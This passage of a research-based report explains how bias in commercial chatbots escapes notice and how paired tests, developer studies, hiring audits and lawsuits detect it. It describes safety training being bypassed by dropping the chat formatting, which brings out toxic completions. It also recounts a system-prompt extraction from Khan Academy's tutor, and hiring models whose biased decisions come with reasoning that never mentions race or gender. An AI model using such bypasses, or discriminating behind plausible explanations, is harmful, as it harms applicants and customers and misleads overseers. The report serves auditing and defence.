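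GPT-4o gave men and women good scores at almost the same rate, with a ratio of 0.997. Its ratio between racial groups was 0.774, because 76.6% of Asian candidates scored well but only 59.3% of Native American candidates did. Eightfold's product had a racial ratio of 0.957. The company was comparing its product with competitors', and the résumés were not matched, so some of the gap may reflect differences in experience. Still, an employer without group data couldn't have calculated any of these ratios, and would have had no reason to look into the gap.

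A business can guess customers' groups from their names, but wrong guesses mix the groups together. If 80% of the guesses are right and the groups are equally large, a real gap of 25% against 23% shrinks to 24.6% against 23.4%. The business then needs about 19,900 people in each group, instead of 7,150, to detect the gap. Information that people do provide may also arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) studies medical records in which a patient's race appears later than it could first have been reported. Anyone who checks for disparities in the meantime has to leave those patients out or guess their race.

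Outsiders can't check commercial chatbots' conversations for defects because businesses keep the logs private, often to protect customers' personal details. Companies also volunteer little about their failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). These filings are for investors, so some companies may have told their customers or another regulator more.

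The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but authorities have no duty to publish them and the definition of "serious" excludes many harms, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Some use leaves no company records at all, such as when an employee secretly pastes applications into a public chatbot. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that employees have good reason to keep quiet about unsanctioned use at work in general.

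### Three companies with partial views

A business rarely builds a chatbot from scratch. One company trains the language model, a vendor turns it into a recruitment or customer service product, and the business uses that product on its applicants or customers.

| Company | What it can usually examine | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | Training data and the results of general bias tests | What became of the people the replies were about |
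| Vendor | Its own instructions, and replies for several clients | The model's training data, and often the clients' final decisions |
| Business using the product | Its own applicants or customers and its decisions | The model's training data, and other clients' results |

France's digital ethics committee, CNPEN, wrote in 2021 that when a chatbot performs a task in a company, it is hard to tell who controls it and who is responsible for what it says. The committee recommended that manufacturers plan ways to control and audit such systems so that responsibility could be traced.

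Businesses that only use an AI system seem less prepared for its faults than those that provide it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that had provided the system had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed one. The difference may reflect how lawyers draft filings more than what the companies knew. A provider can also change a system without telling the businesses that use it, so a clean test result from last year may not apply to the current model.

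### Clean tests and realistic prompts

Splitting the work between companies matters most if a model behaves differently when a business uses it than in its maker's tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that this can happen in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the names on real résumés from information technology workers to signal race and gender, then asked models whether each applicant should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate, and they averaged the results across the versions.

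When the prompt contained only a résumé and these basic instructions, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points in any of the four open models they tested. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also looked unbiased, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when these three had to reason before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this last test because the newer model rejected almost everyone.) The largest gaps reached 12 points.

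Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, as in most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit. The gap was about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture, which had seemed a likely cause.

Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the bias. The researchers searched it for any mention of race or gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender there either. A manager reviewing the decisions one by one would have found a sensible explanation for each.

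According to the formula above, an employer could detect a 10-point gap with about 250 applicants in each group. The number of cases is therefore a smaller obstacle than the need for data on each applicant's group and a reason to doubt the maker's tests. Repairing the fault also requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap in the open models to 2.5 points or less by altering the internal activity associated with race and gender, which a business that rents a model over the internet can't do. The model's maker can, but may not know that this employer's prompt produces a gap.

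Realistic details don't always produce bias. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, including posts in law, medicine and education. They found little or no bias when names suggested an applicant's race or, in India, caste. It isn't clear why their results differ from those of Karvonen and Marks, because they used different models and included job descriptions, which Karvonen and Marks mostly left out. An employer can't safely assume either result applies to its own product without testing it as configured.

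### What businesses and developers measure

Most businesses monitor their chatbots for faults other than bias. Bajaj explains that standard monitoring tracks errors, response times and availability. These measures don't show whether a chatbot gives some people worse answers than others. In 19 of the 36 publicly documented failures Bajaj collected, no alert went off, and people found the fault through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for failures of the tests themselves. Bajaj chose and labelled the cases, and only a few concern bias, so these figures may not apply more widely.

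Bajaj also separates failures that a business can't detect with any available measurement from failures that it could measure but doesn't. Unequal treatment is the first kind if the business has no group data, and the second if it has the data but never compares the groups.

Business figures usually come as averages, which hide what happens to small groups. If a help desk solves 90% of problems for most customers but only 80% for a minority that makes up a tenth of all customers, its overall rate is 89%. A manager would hardly notice the difference between 89% and 90%.

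Some business metrics can improve as a chatbot treats customers worse. An insurer's chatbot that persuades one group to accept lower settlements reduces costs, and the customers who accept don't complain. If a chatbot gives some people vague answers, they may ask more questions, which a dashboard can record as higher engagement.

Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, argued that commercial developers had concentrated on legal liability and neglected stereotyping in the early years of ChatGPT and its rivals. Published descriptions of safety training mostly covered topics such as crime, hate and unqualified medical or legal advice. Reports on earlier models, including GPT-3, had given scores on bias tests, but reports on newer ones seldom did.

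The researchers tested seven open models from that period by giving them the beginnings of questions, such as "Why are" or "What should", followed by the name of one of 171 social groups. Six of the models produced between 0 and 12 toxic completions each, and the seventh, Falcon, produced 162. When the researchers removed the formatting that tells a model it is taking part in a chat, the same six models produced between 106 and 155 each. A business that builds a model into its own software may not use the chat format in which the developer trained the model to be safe. Adding a system prompt that asked for safe behaviour did not reliably reduce toxic completions, and in Falcon it raised the number from 162 to 222.

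These results show that safety training had left a lot of stereotyping in place. The claim about legal motives is less certain, because we can see from published reports what developers chose to describe, but not why. Meta's list for Llama 2 also included discrimination. Companies have since become more willing to acknowledge the risk. Allmendinger and colleagues examined incidents in which discriminatory or toxic content affected whole groups. In 85% of those before 2024, the companies had never mentioned that type of risk in their filings, compared with 3% since. Many of these mentions are a general sentence or two, and a company can warn investors that AI may be biased without checking its own AI for bias.

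### Cases that cut against the claim

Offensive replies from Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3 became known within weeks, although both chatbots talked to one person at a time. Anyone could try them, so these cases show only that one-to-one chat doesn't keep a fault hidden when outsiders can ask the same question.

Amazon's hiring tool is a better counterexample, although it was not a chatbot. Anzenberg and colleagues describe how it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had begun building the tool in 2014 and had noticed by 2015 that it was not treating men and women equally. Amazon's staff therefore found a covert bias within about a year, without an outside audience, and the public learned of it about three years later. Using the date of the news report would greatly overstate how long detection took.

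*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) lists the bias in Amazon's résumé-scoring tool among the harms that become clear only through research, along with racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Amazon had the résumés, the scores and a technical team working on the tool. A small firm that buys a finished product has much less data and technical help for finding bias.

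Covert bias can also last a long time in public use, as it did in Twitter's cropping algorithm and Zo's unequal blocking of religions. Millions of people had used ChatGPT for more than a year before researchers showed that models of its generation judged writers by their dialect.

Even when the public notices a bias, companies may correct only the most embarrassing examples. Leidinger and Rogers recall that Google removed the search suggestion "are Jews evil" after press attention. UN Women used screenshots of sexist search suggestions in a 2013 campaign, but ten years later a study by the same two researchers found that search engines still moderated suggestions about gender relatively lightly.

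| | Public setting | Commercial setting |
|---|---|---|
| Overt bias | Under a day for Tay and Grok, at most 17 days for Lee Luda, at most 7 months for Zo | No well-documented case here, though Air Canada's passenger shows that one customer can expose a bad reply |
| Covert bias | Up to 19 months for Zo, at least 20 for Twitter's cropping | About a year for Amazon's staff, and three more for the public |

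The table has too few entries to prove anything about settings, but it suggests that the kind of bias matters at least as much as the audience.

### No study compares the two settings

No published study seems to have measured detection time separately for public and commercial chatbots. The nearest figure comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who studied incidents involving AI of every kind, from chatbots to cars. For incidents with both dates known, the date under which a database lists the incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 5 to 485 days. The researchers did not divide the delays by setting.

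People may also detect an incident long before it enters a database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles. People notice a car crash at once, so most of that delay probably came after detection.

The databases are also weakest on the faults that matter most here, those whose harm builds up gradually. They usually define an incident as a single event, so gradual harms are probably largely missing from them, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Mengesha and colleagues likewise warn that databases based on news reports favour sudden and dramatic events over slow and diffuse ones. A better study would introduce the same harmless defect into matched public and commercial chatbots, with the companies' consent, and measure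 how long it took to be reported in each. The defect could be a preference for one of two invented brands, so that no real group suffered.

### Which factor explains most

Of the four factors that might make detection faster in public, the one best supported by existing cases is whether a single reply is enough to show the fault. Most of the overt faults in chatbots and algorithms that anyone could use surfaced within hours or weeks, while the covert ones took more than a year and a half. A larger audience makes it much more likely that somebody will report a slur, but even if a million people use a chatbot, someone who sees only one polite reply has no other reply to compare it with.

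Being able to reproduce a reply probably comes next. Twitter users could confirm the cropping bias within days because they could repeat the test themselves, whereas outsiders can't test an insurer's internal tool. For covert bias, this is the clearest advantage of a public setting, but it helps only after someone suspects a problem.

The size of the audience matters mainly for noticing overt bias. A business may prefer not to know whether its chatbot is biased, but the risk of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation gives it a reason to check, and it has records that the public can't see.

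There is fairly good evidence that people notice slurs and other open abuse sooner in public use than in commercial use, although they could notice them just as quickly in a business chatbot with many customers. It is plausible but unproven that people also notice covert bias sooner in public use. Covert bias can go unnoticed for years in either setting, until someone who can compare many replies has a reason to do so.

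## How bias in commercial chatbots is found

An outsider can compare many of a chatbot's replies by posing as a series of customers, and a developer can make the same comparison using real customers' messages. Laws and lawsuits can require a business to make the comparison itself or hand over its records.

### Paired tests from outside

Suppose a tester suspects that a letting agency's chatbot treats people differently according to their names. A paired test would go like this:

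1. Choose an outcome that anyone would score the same way, such as whether the chatbot offers a viewing.
2. Write messages that real customers might send.
3. Make two copies of each message that differ only in the name.
4. Send every copy in a new conversation and in random order, so that earlier messages and changes to the system don't favour one group.
5. Count the pairs in which the chatbot made different decisions, and note whom each one favoured.

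Only the pairs with different decisions can show a preference. If names don't matter, these pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses.

Let ψ be the share of pairs with different decisions and *d* the gap between the groups' success rates. The number of pairs needed is approximately

n = (z_a + z_b)² × (ψ − d²) / d²

At 5% significance and 80% power, the squared sum is again about 7.85. If the chatbot favours one group in 3% of pairs and the other in 1%, then ψ is 4%, the gap is 2 percentage points, and the tester needs about 780 pairs. The tester would expect the chatbot to favour one group in about 23 of those pairs and the other in about 8. Tossing a coin 31 times would give a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

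An employer comparing unrelated applicants needed about 14,300 people, 7,150 in each group, to detect the same gap, whereas 780 pairs require only 1,560 messages. Pairing reduces the number needed because both messages describe the same person, so differences in income or experience cancel out. The reduction is smaller if the chatbot's decisions vary by chance.

| Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed to detect a two-point gap |
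|---|---|
| 4% | 780 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 20% | 3,920 |
| 36.5% | 7,150 |

In the last row, the chatbot ignores everything except the name and randomly accepts 25% of one group and 23% of the other. Pairing doesn't help in this case, because nothing the two messages share affects the decision. A tester can estimate how many of the differing decisions are due to chance by also sending pairs of identical messages.

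Such a test costs little if the tester can reach the model through a programming interface. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that having a general language model score 1,000 résumés against a job cost between $0.80 and $21, depending on the model. At those prices, 780 pairs would cost between about $1 and $33. But many business chatbots accept messages only through a website or an app, so somebody has to type them in, and labour becomes the main expense.

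A tester can also give a system two résumés and ask it to choose between them. Roy and colleagues found that the order of the résumés significantly changed which one a model picked, so the tester has to run every comparison in both orders. They also found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass or fail did. If a system gives scores, recording them may reveal differences that don't show in its final decisions.

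### Pairs that differ in more than one way

It is hard to write two messages that differ only in what they signal about the writer's social group, especially when the signal is a dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used to test for dialect prejudice. Crowdworkers without linguistic training had translated the tweets into standard English, with instructions to correct punctuation, spell out abbreviations and remove emoticons. As a result, the translations were more formal than the originals as well as being in a different dialect.

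Under the instructions, they also had to keep swear words, except for one racial slur. Even so, in more than 10% of pairs the original had more swearing than the translation. If a model described the original's author as rude, the swearing could have been the reason.

This criticism weakens the evidence from the matched tweets, including the later ratings by Kondapally and colleagues, who used the same pairs. It doesn't overturn the finding of dialect prejudice, because Hofmann and colleagues also found this prejudice using unrelated tweets, the kind of comparison Harvey and colleagues recommend.

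### BiasAsker's questions about groups

*BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test chatbots for bias automatically and on a large scale. The researchers collected 841 social groups from existing datasets, along with 8,110 properties that people attribute to groups out of prejudice, such as being poor or violent. The properties came from posts on Twitter, Reddit and hate sites. The program could turn any of the almost seven million pairs of group and property into a question. The researchers used a small selection of these pairs to test ten systems, including ChatGPT, GPT-3 and the assistants on three brands of Chinese phone.

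Many of the systems deflected insulting questions, so the researchers wrote a flattering opposite for each property. XiaoBing, for example, avoided saying which of two groups was more stupid but answered when asked which was smarter.

The researchers measured two kinds of bias, which roughly match overt and covert bias. A reply showed *absolute bias* if it openly ranked one group above another. To measure *relative bias*, they asked the same questions about each group separately and compared how often the system agreed. For example, ChatGPT agreed with one of three questions suggesting that short people are smart, but with none of the same questions about tall people.

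According to the paper, up to 32.83% of the questions triggered bias. This maximum is the rate of openly biased replies from Jovi, the assistant on Vivo phones, and doesn't come from a paired comparison. The average across the ten systems was about 20%, and ChatGPT's rate was 2.72%.

Jovi's overall rate is also uncertain because it is higher than the paper's rate for any single kind of group, such as age or religion. The highest of those rates is 32.47%. An overall rate can't be higher than every rate that goes into it, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong or use a different base. ChatGPT's low rate of 2.72% is uncertain for another reason. The program that classified the replies agreed with human labels 93% of the time in a check on 2,600 replies, so classification errors could account for much of that rate.

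The systems have changed greatly since 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The method also has a lasting weakness as a test of commercial chatbots. Few customers ask a help desk which ethnic group is smarter, and a chatbot that refuses all such questions could still give some customers worse service.

### Dialect and Amazon's shopping assistant

Harvey and colleagues directly tested Rufus, the assistant that answers product questions in Amazon's American app and website. Amazon built Rufus on its own language model, so tests of other companies' models reveal little about it.

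The researchers started with questions Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers were asking. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists, to rewrite the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typing errors. This produced 720 prompts, or 30 for each combination of dialect and style. They typed each prompt into the app, cleared the chat history each time, and recorded whether Rufus gave an answer that was wrong or seemed uncertain. Repeating a prompt consistently gave the same reply, so they sent each one only once.

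Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard English. It also gave unsure answers more often to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English. Typing errors in the prompts made the replies worse, particularly when the prompts were in nonstandard dialects.

Much of the trouble came from questions without the word "is", which African American and Singaporean English often leave out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a particular product included the verb, Rufus answered wrongly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the same kind of question left it out, Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. The 36 prompts included several versions of the same questions, so the exact rate is uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

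A shopper who received links to other jackets would probably think that Rufus had misunderstood, and would have no reason to suspect that the dialect mattered. The fault is therefore a good example of covert bias. It is also easier to repair than a general prejudice. Harvey and colleagues suggest that training Rufus to handle this and other common grammatical patterns could improve its service dramatically. They could not tell from the replies whether the fault came from Rufus's training data, its instructions or the component that searches Amazon's catalogue.

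The test shows how Rufus treats text written in a dialect, which may differ from how it treats the dialect's speakers. Nobody knows how often speakers of African American English leave out "is" when they type a question to a shopping assistant. The rewriting program also changed the prompts more for some dialects than for others. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the standard ones, so the lack of a significant difference for that dialect is weak evidence that Rufus treats it equally.

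Typing 720 prompts takes time, so the researchers also tried auditing a copy. They found what was supposedly Rufus's system prompt on the internet, gave it to GPT-4o-mini and sent the copy 1,620 prompts automatically. On prompts given to both, the copy and the real Rufus matched more than 90% of the time on whether they expressed uncertainty. This may be weak evidence that the copy was accurate, because if each independently expressed uncertainty in only 5% of replies, they would still match about 90% of the time. The copy also had no access to the product catalogue, so the researchers could not use it to repeat the test of wrong answers. Copies work best when the tester knows which model the business uses and what instructions it has added. Those instructions are sometimes easy to get. In October 2024 the researchers asked Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot for its system prompt and received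 a realistic-looking one.

### OpenAI's study of its users' names

A developer can look for bias using messages that customers have sent. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this with real ChatGPT messages in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. By "first-person fairness" they mean fairness to the user, rather than to someone the chatbot is judging, such as a job applicant.

ChatGPT can learn a user's name from its Memory feature, which saves facts from earlier conversations, or from *custom instructions*, a short profile that the user writes. At the time of the study, it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first message of each conversation and had ChatGPT answer it again, with a different name for the user each time. They left out the rest of the conversation because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. The final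 set contained 1.1 million English messages, sorted into 66 tasks such as writing a story or giving career advice. The researchers used 30 names to test for gender bias and another 320 to test combinations of gender and four racial or ethnic groups.

To avoid reading private messages themselves, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the replies. It received a message and two replies and judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. The researchers didn't tell it which reply had gone to whom. When they did tell it in early trials, it labelled almost any difference as harmful, and often still did after they swapped the names.

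Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. Suppose ChatGPT suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore calculated a net rate:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

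In this example the net rate is zero, as it should be.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest in open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Accuracy, clarity and other measures of quality did not differ significantly by gender or race.

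There were also small differences in style. GPT-4o judged that the user with a female name got the simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. In stories, the main character was slightly more likely to be female if the user had a female name. An outsider would have trouble finding even the stereotypes at these rates. Detecting a net rate of 0.1% takes roughly 9,600 pairs if reverse stereotypes are a tenth as common as the usual kind, which is about what the study found for GPT-4o mini.

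The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the last main stage of post-training. Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterward on a selection of tasks. This is better evidence about training than the dialect study's comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because it tests the same models at both stages. But it only covers bias linked to names, a cue that developers know about. The method changes the name on a message and keeps the user's dialect and choice of subject the same, so it can't detect bias against the way people write.

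Using GPT-4o as the judge is another limitation, because it may miss stereotypes that it shares. The researchers compared its ratings with people's average ratings of 50 pairs of replies to public messages. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, about 0.75 for stereotypes of Black and Asian people, and 0.34 for stereotypes of Hispanic people, so the gender results are the most reliable.

### What firms choose to publish

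OpenAI published an unflattering result for its older model, along with the system messages that outsiders need to repeat the test with invented users. But nobody outside the company can check the original figures, because the users' messages are private. Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the Memory feature through OpenAI's programming interface. For GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from custom instructions. Someone who followed the published method would therefore tend to find about half the bias that Memory users encounter.

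A firm also decides which results to emphasise. Eightfold, the hiring software company, reported that its own product produced "significantly more equitable outcomes" than general language models. That was true for race, as described earlier. For gender, its product had an impact ratio of 0.933, lower than those of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (0.997) and o3-mini (0.938). The paper's opening summary gives the figures for race, and for race and gender combined, but not for gender alone. Readers can find the gender figures in the results because Eightfold published the study.

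A firm whose product did badly would have less reason to publish its results, so published studies by developers and vendors probably make the industry look better than it is, even if each study is accurate. OpenAI said that its teams would use new internal tests to track and reduce these biases. Publishing the results of those tests regularly, whether good or bad, would be more informative than a single study.

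### New York's audit law

Legislators have tried to make firms check for bias. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers may not use an automated tool for hiring decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined.

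The law doesn't require a tool to reach any particular impact ratio, and the usual four-fifths threshold wouldn't catch small gaps. If a chatbot passes 25% of one group and 23% of another, the ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8. Unlike a paired test, an impact ratio can't separate bias from real differences in qualifications.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count, with 19 audits published in the first six months.

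These low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of one. Under the city's rules, the law applies if an employer relies solely on a "simplified output", such as a score or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One firm could therefore need an audit while another firm using the same software does not.

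This definition fits language models poorly. Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph about each applicant and a recruiter decides whom to interview. A paragraph isn't obviously a simplified output, and the recruiter can say that other factors mattered more. The employer could reasonably conclude that it needs no audit, even if lukewarm wording kept some applicants from getting an interview.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to keep them private, since published results could be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Such a lawsuit could cost much more than the penalty for failing to comply, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one violation.

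New York State's comptroller also called enforcement of the law ineffective in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but when the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. It has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

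Even a conscientious auditor has to make choices that affect the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave open how auditors gain access to the system, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. *Null Compliance* adds that auditors normally have no access to the vendor's training data or the workings of its software, so they may find a low impact ratio but be unable to trace its cause.

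*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. But the law did lead employers to publish reports that outsiders can study. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected and analysed these reports in *Auditing the Audits*.

### Lawsuits and the EU's postponed duties

Fair-housing groups had testers pose as renters long before chatbots existed. In 2023 Open Communities, a group in Illinois, sued the property manager Harbor Group and PERQ, the company that supplied its leasing chatbot. The suit alleged that the chatbot turned away people who planned to pay with government housing vouchers, and that this disproportionately affected Black renters, who are more likely to use vouchers. The parties settled in early 2024.

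Training data played no clear part in this case. The alleged wrong was a blanket refusal of vouchers, which a chatbot can deliver from a simple script or instruction. A tester could discover the refusal with one message, but no reply mentioned race, so showing the racial effect required knowing who uses vouchers. The case is good evidence that testers can expose a discriminatory rule in a commercial chatbot, but it is not evidence about prejudice learned from text.

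Mobley v. Workday concerns recruitment software that applicants can't test in this way. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its system. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that software made the decision, but not that the decision was biased. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

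Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and the case covers a range of screening tools, so it isn't yet evidence about language models. But a court can order a company to produce records that could show how one vendor's software treated applicants to many employers, which neither an applicant nor an outside tester could find out.

The EU's AI Act is meant to catch problems earlier. It classes AI for recruitment as high-risk and will require providers to check their data for possible biases, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Shopping assistants are generally not high-risk, so these duties would not have required Amazon to look for the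 fault in Rufus.

### Access, cost and the bias each method can find

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it finds best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test from outside | Permission to send messages, as any customer can | A few dollars by programming interface, or days of typing | Covert bias linked to a cue the tester chose | Internal tools, and cues nobody thought to test |
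| Developer's study of real messages | Private conversations and the model | Staff time and millions of generated replies | Very small differences across many tasks | Bias the judging model shares, and anything the firm doesn't measure |
| Audit of hiring outcomes | The tool's results and applicants' groups | An independent auditor every year | Large gaps between groups in scores or selection | Small gaps, causes, and tools the employer considers exempt |
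| Lawsuit | A plaintiff with grounds to sue | Years of legal work | Discriminatory rules, and patterns in records a court orders a firm to produce | Bias that nobody suspects |

A paired test by outsiders is the most efficient way to find bias in a chatbot that customers can question. The Rufus audit found a serious fault with 720 messages and no help from Amazon. A developer's study can detect differences too small for most outsiders to find, but the public has to trust the developer's account of them. Hiring audits and lawsuits can examine systems that outsiders can't test, but both are slow. Audits depend on an employer admitting that the law applies, and lawsuits depend on an applicant suspecting discrimination.

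Bias is easy to miss with all four methods when a chatbot writes notes about people for an employee to read. Outsiders can't send it messages, and the people in the notes seldom see them. OpenAI studied how ChatGPT treats its users, not the people they ask it to assess, and New York's Local Law 144 may not cover written summaries. The employer or its vendor could run a paired test on such a system in an afternoon for the price of a meal, but the law doesn't require one.
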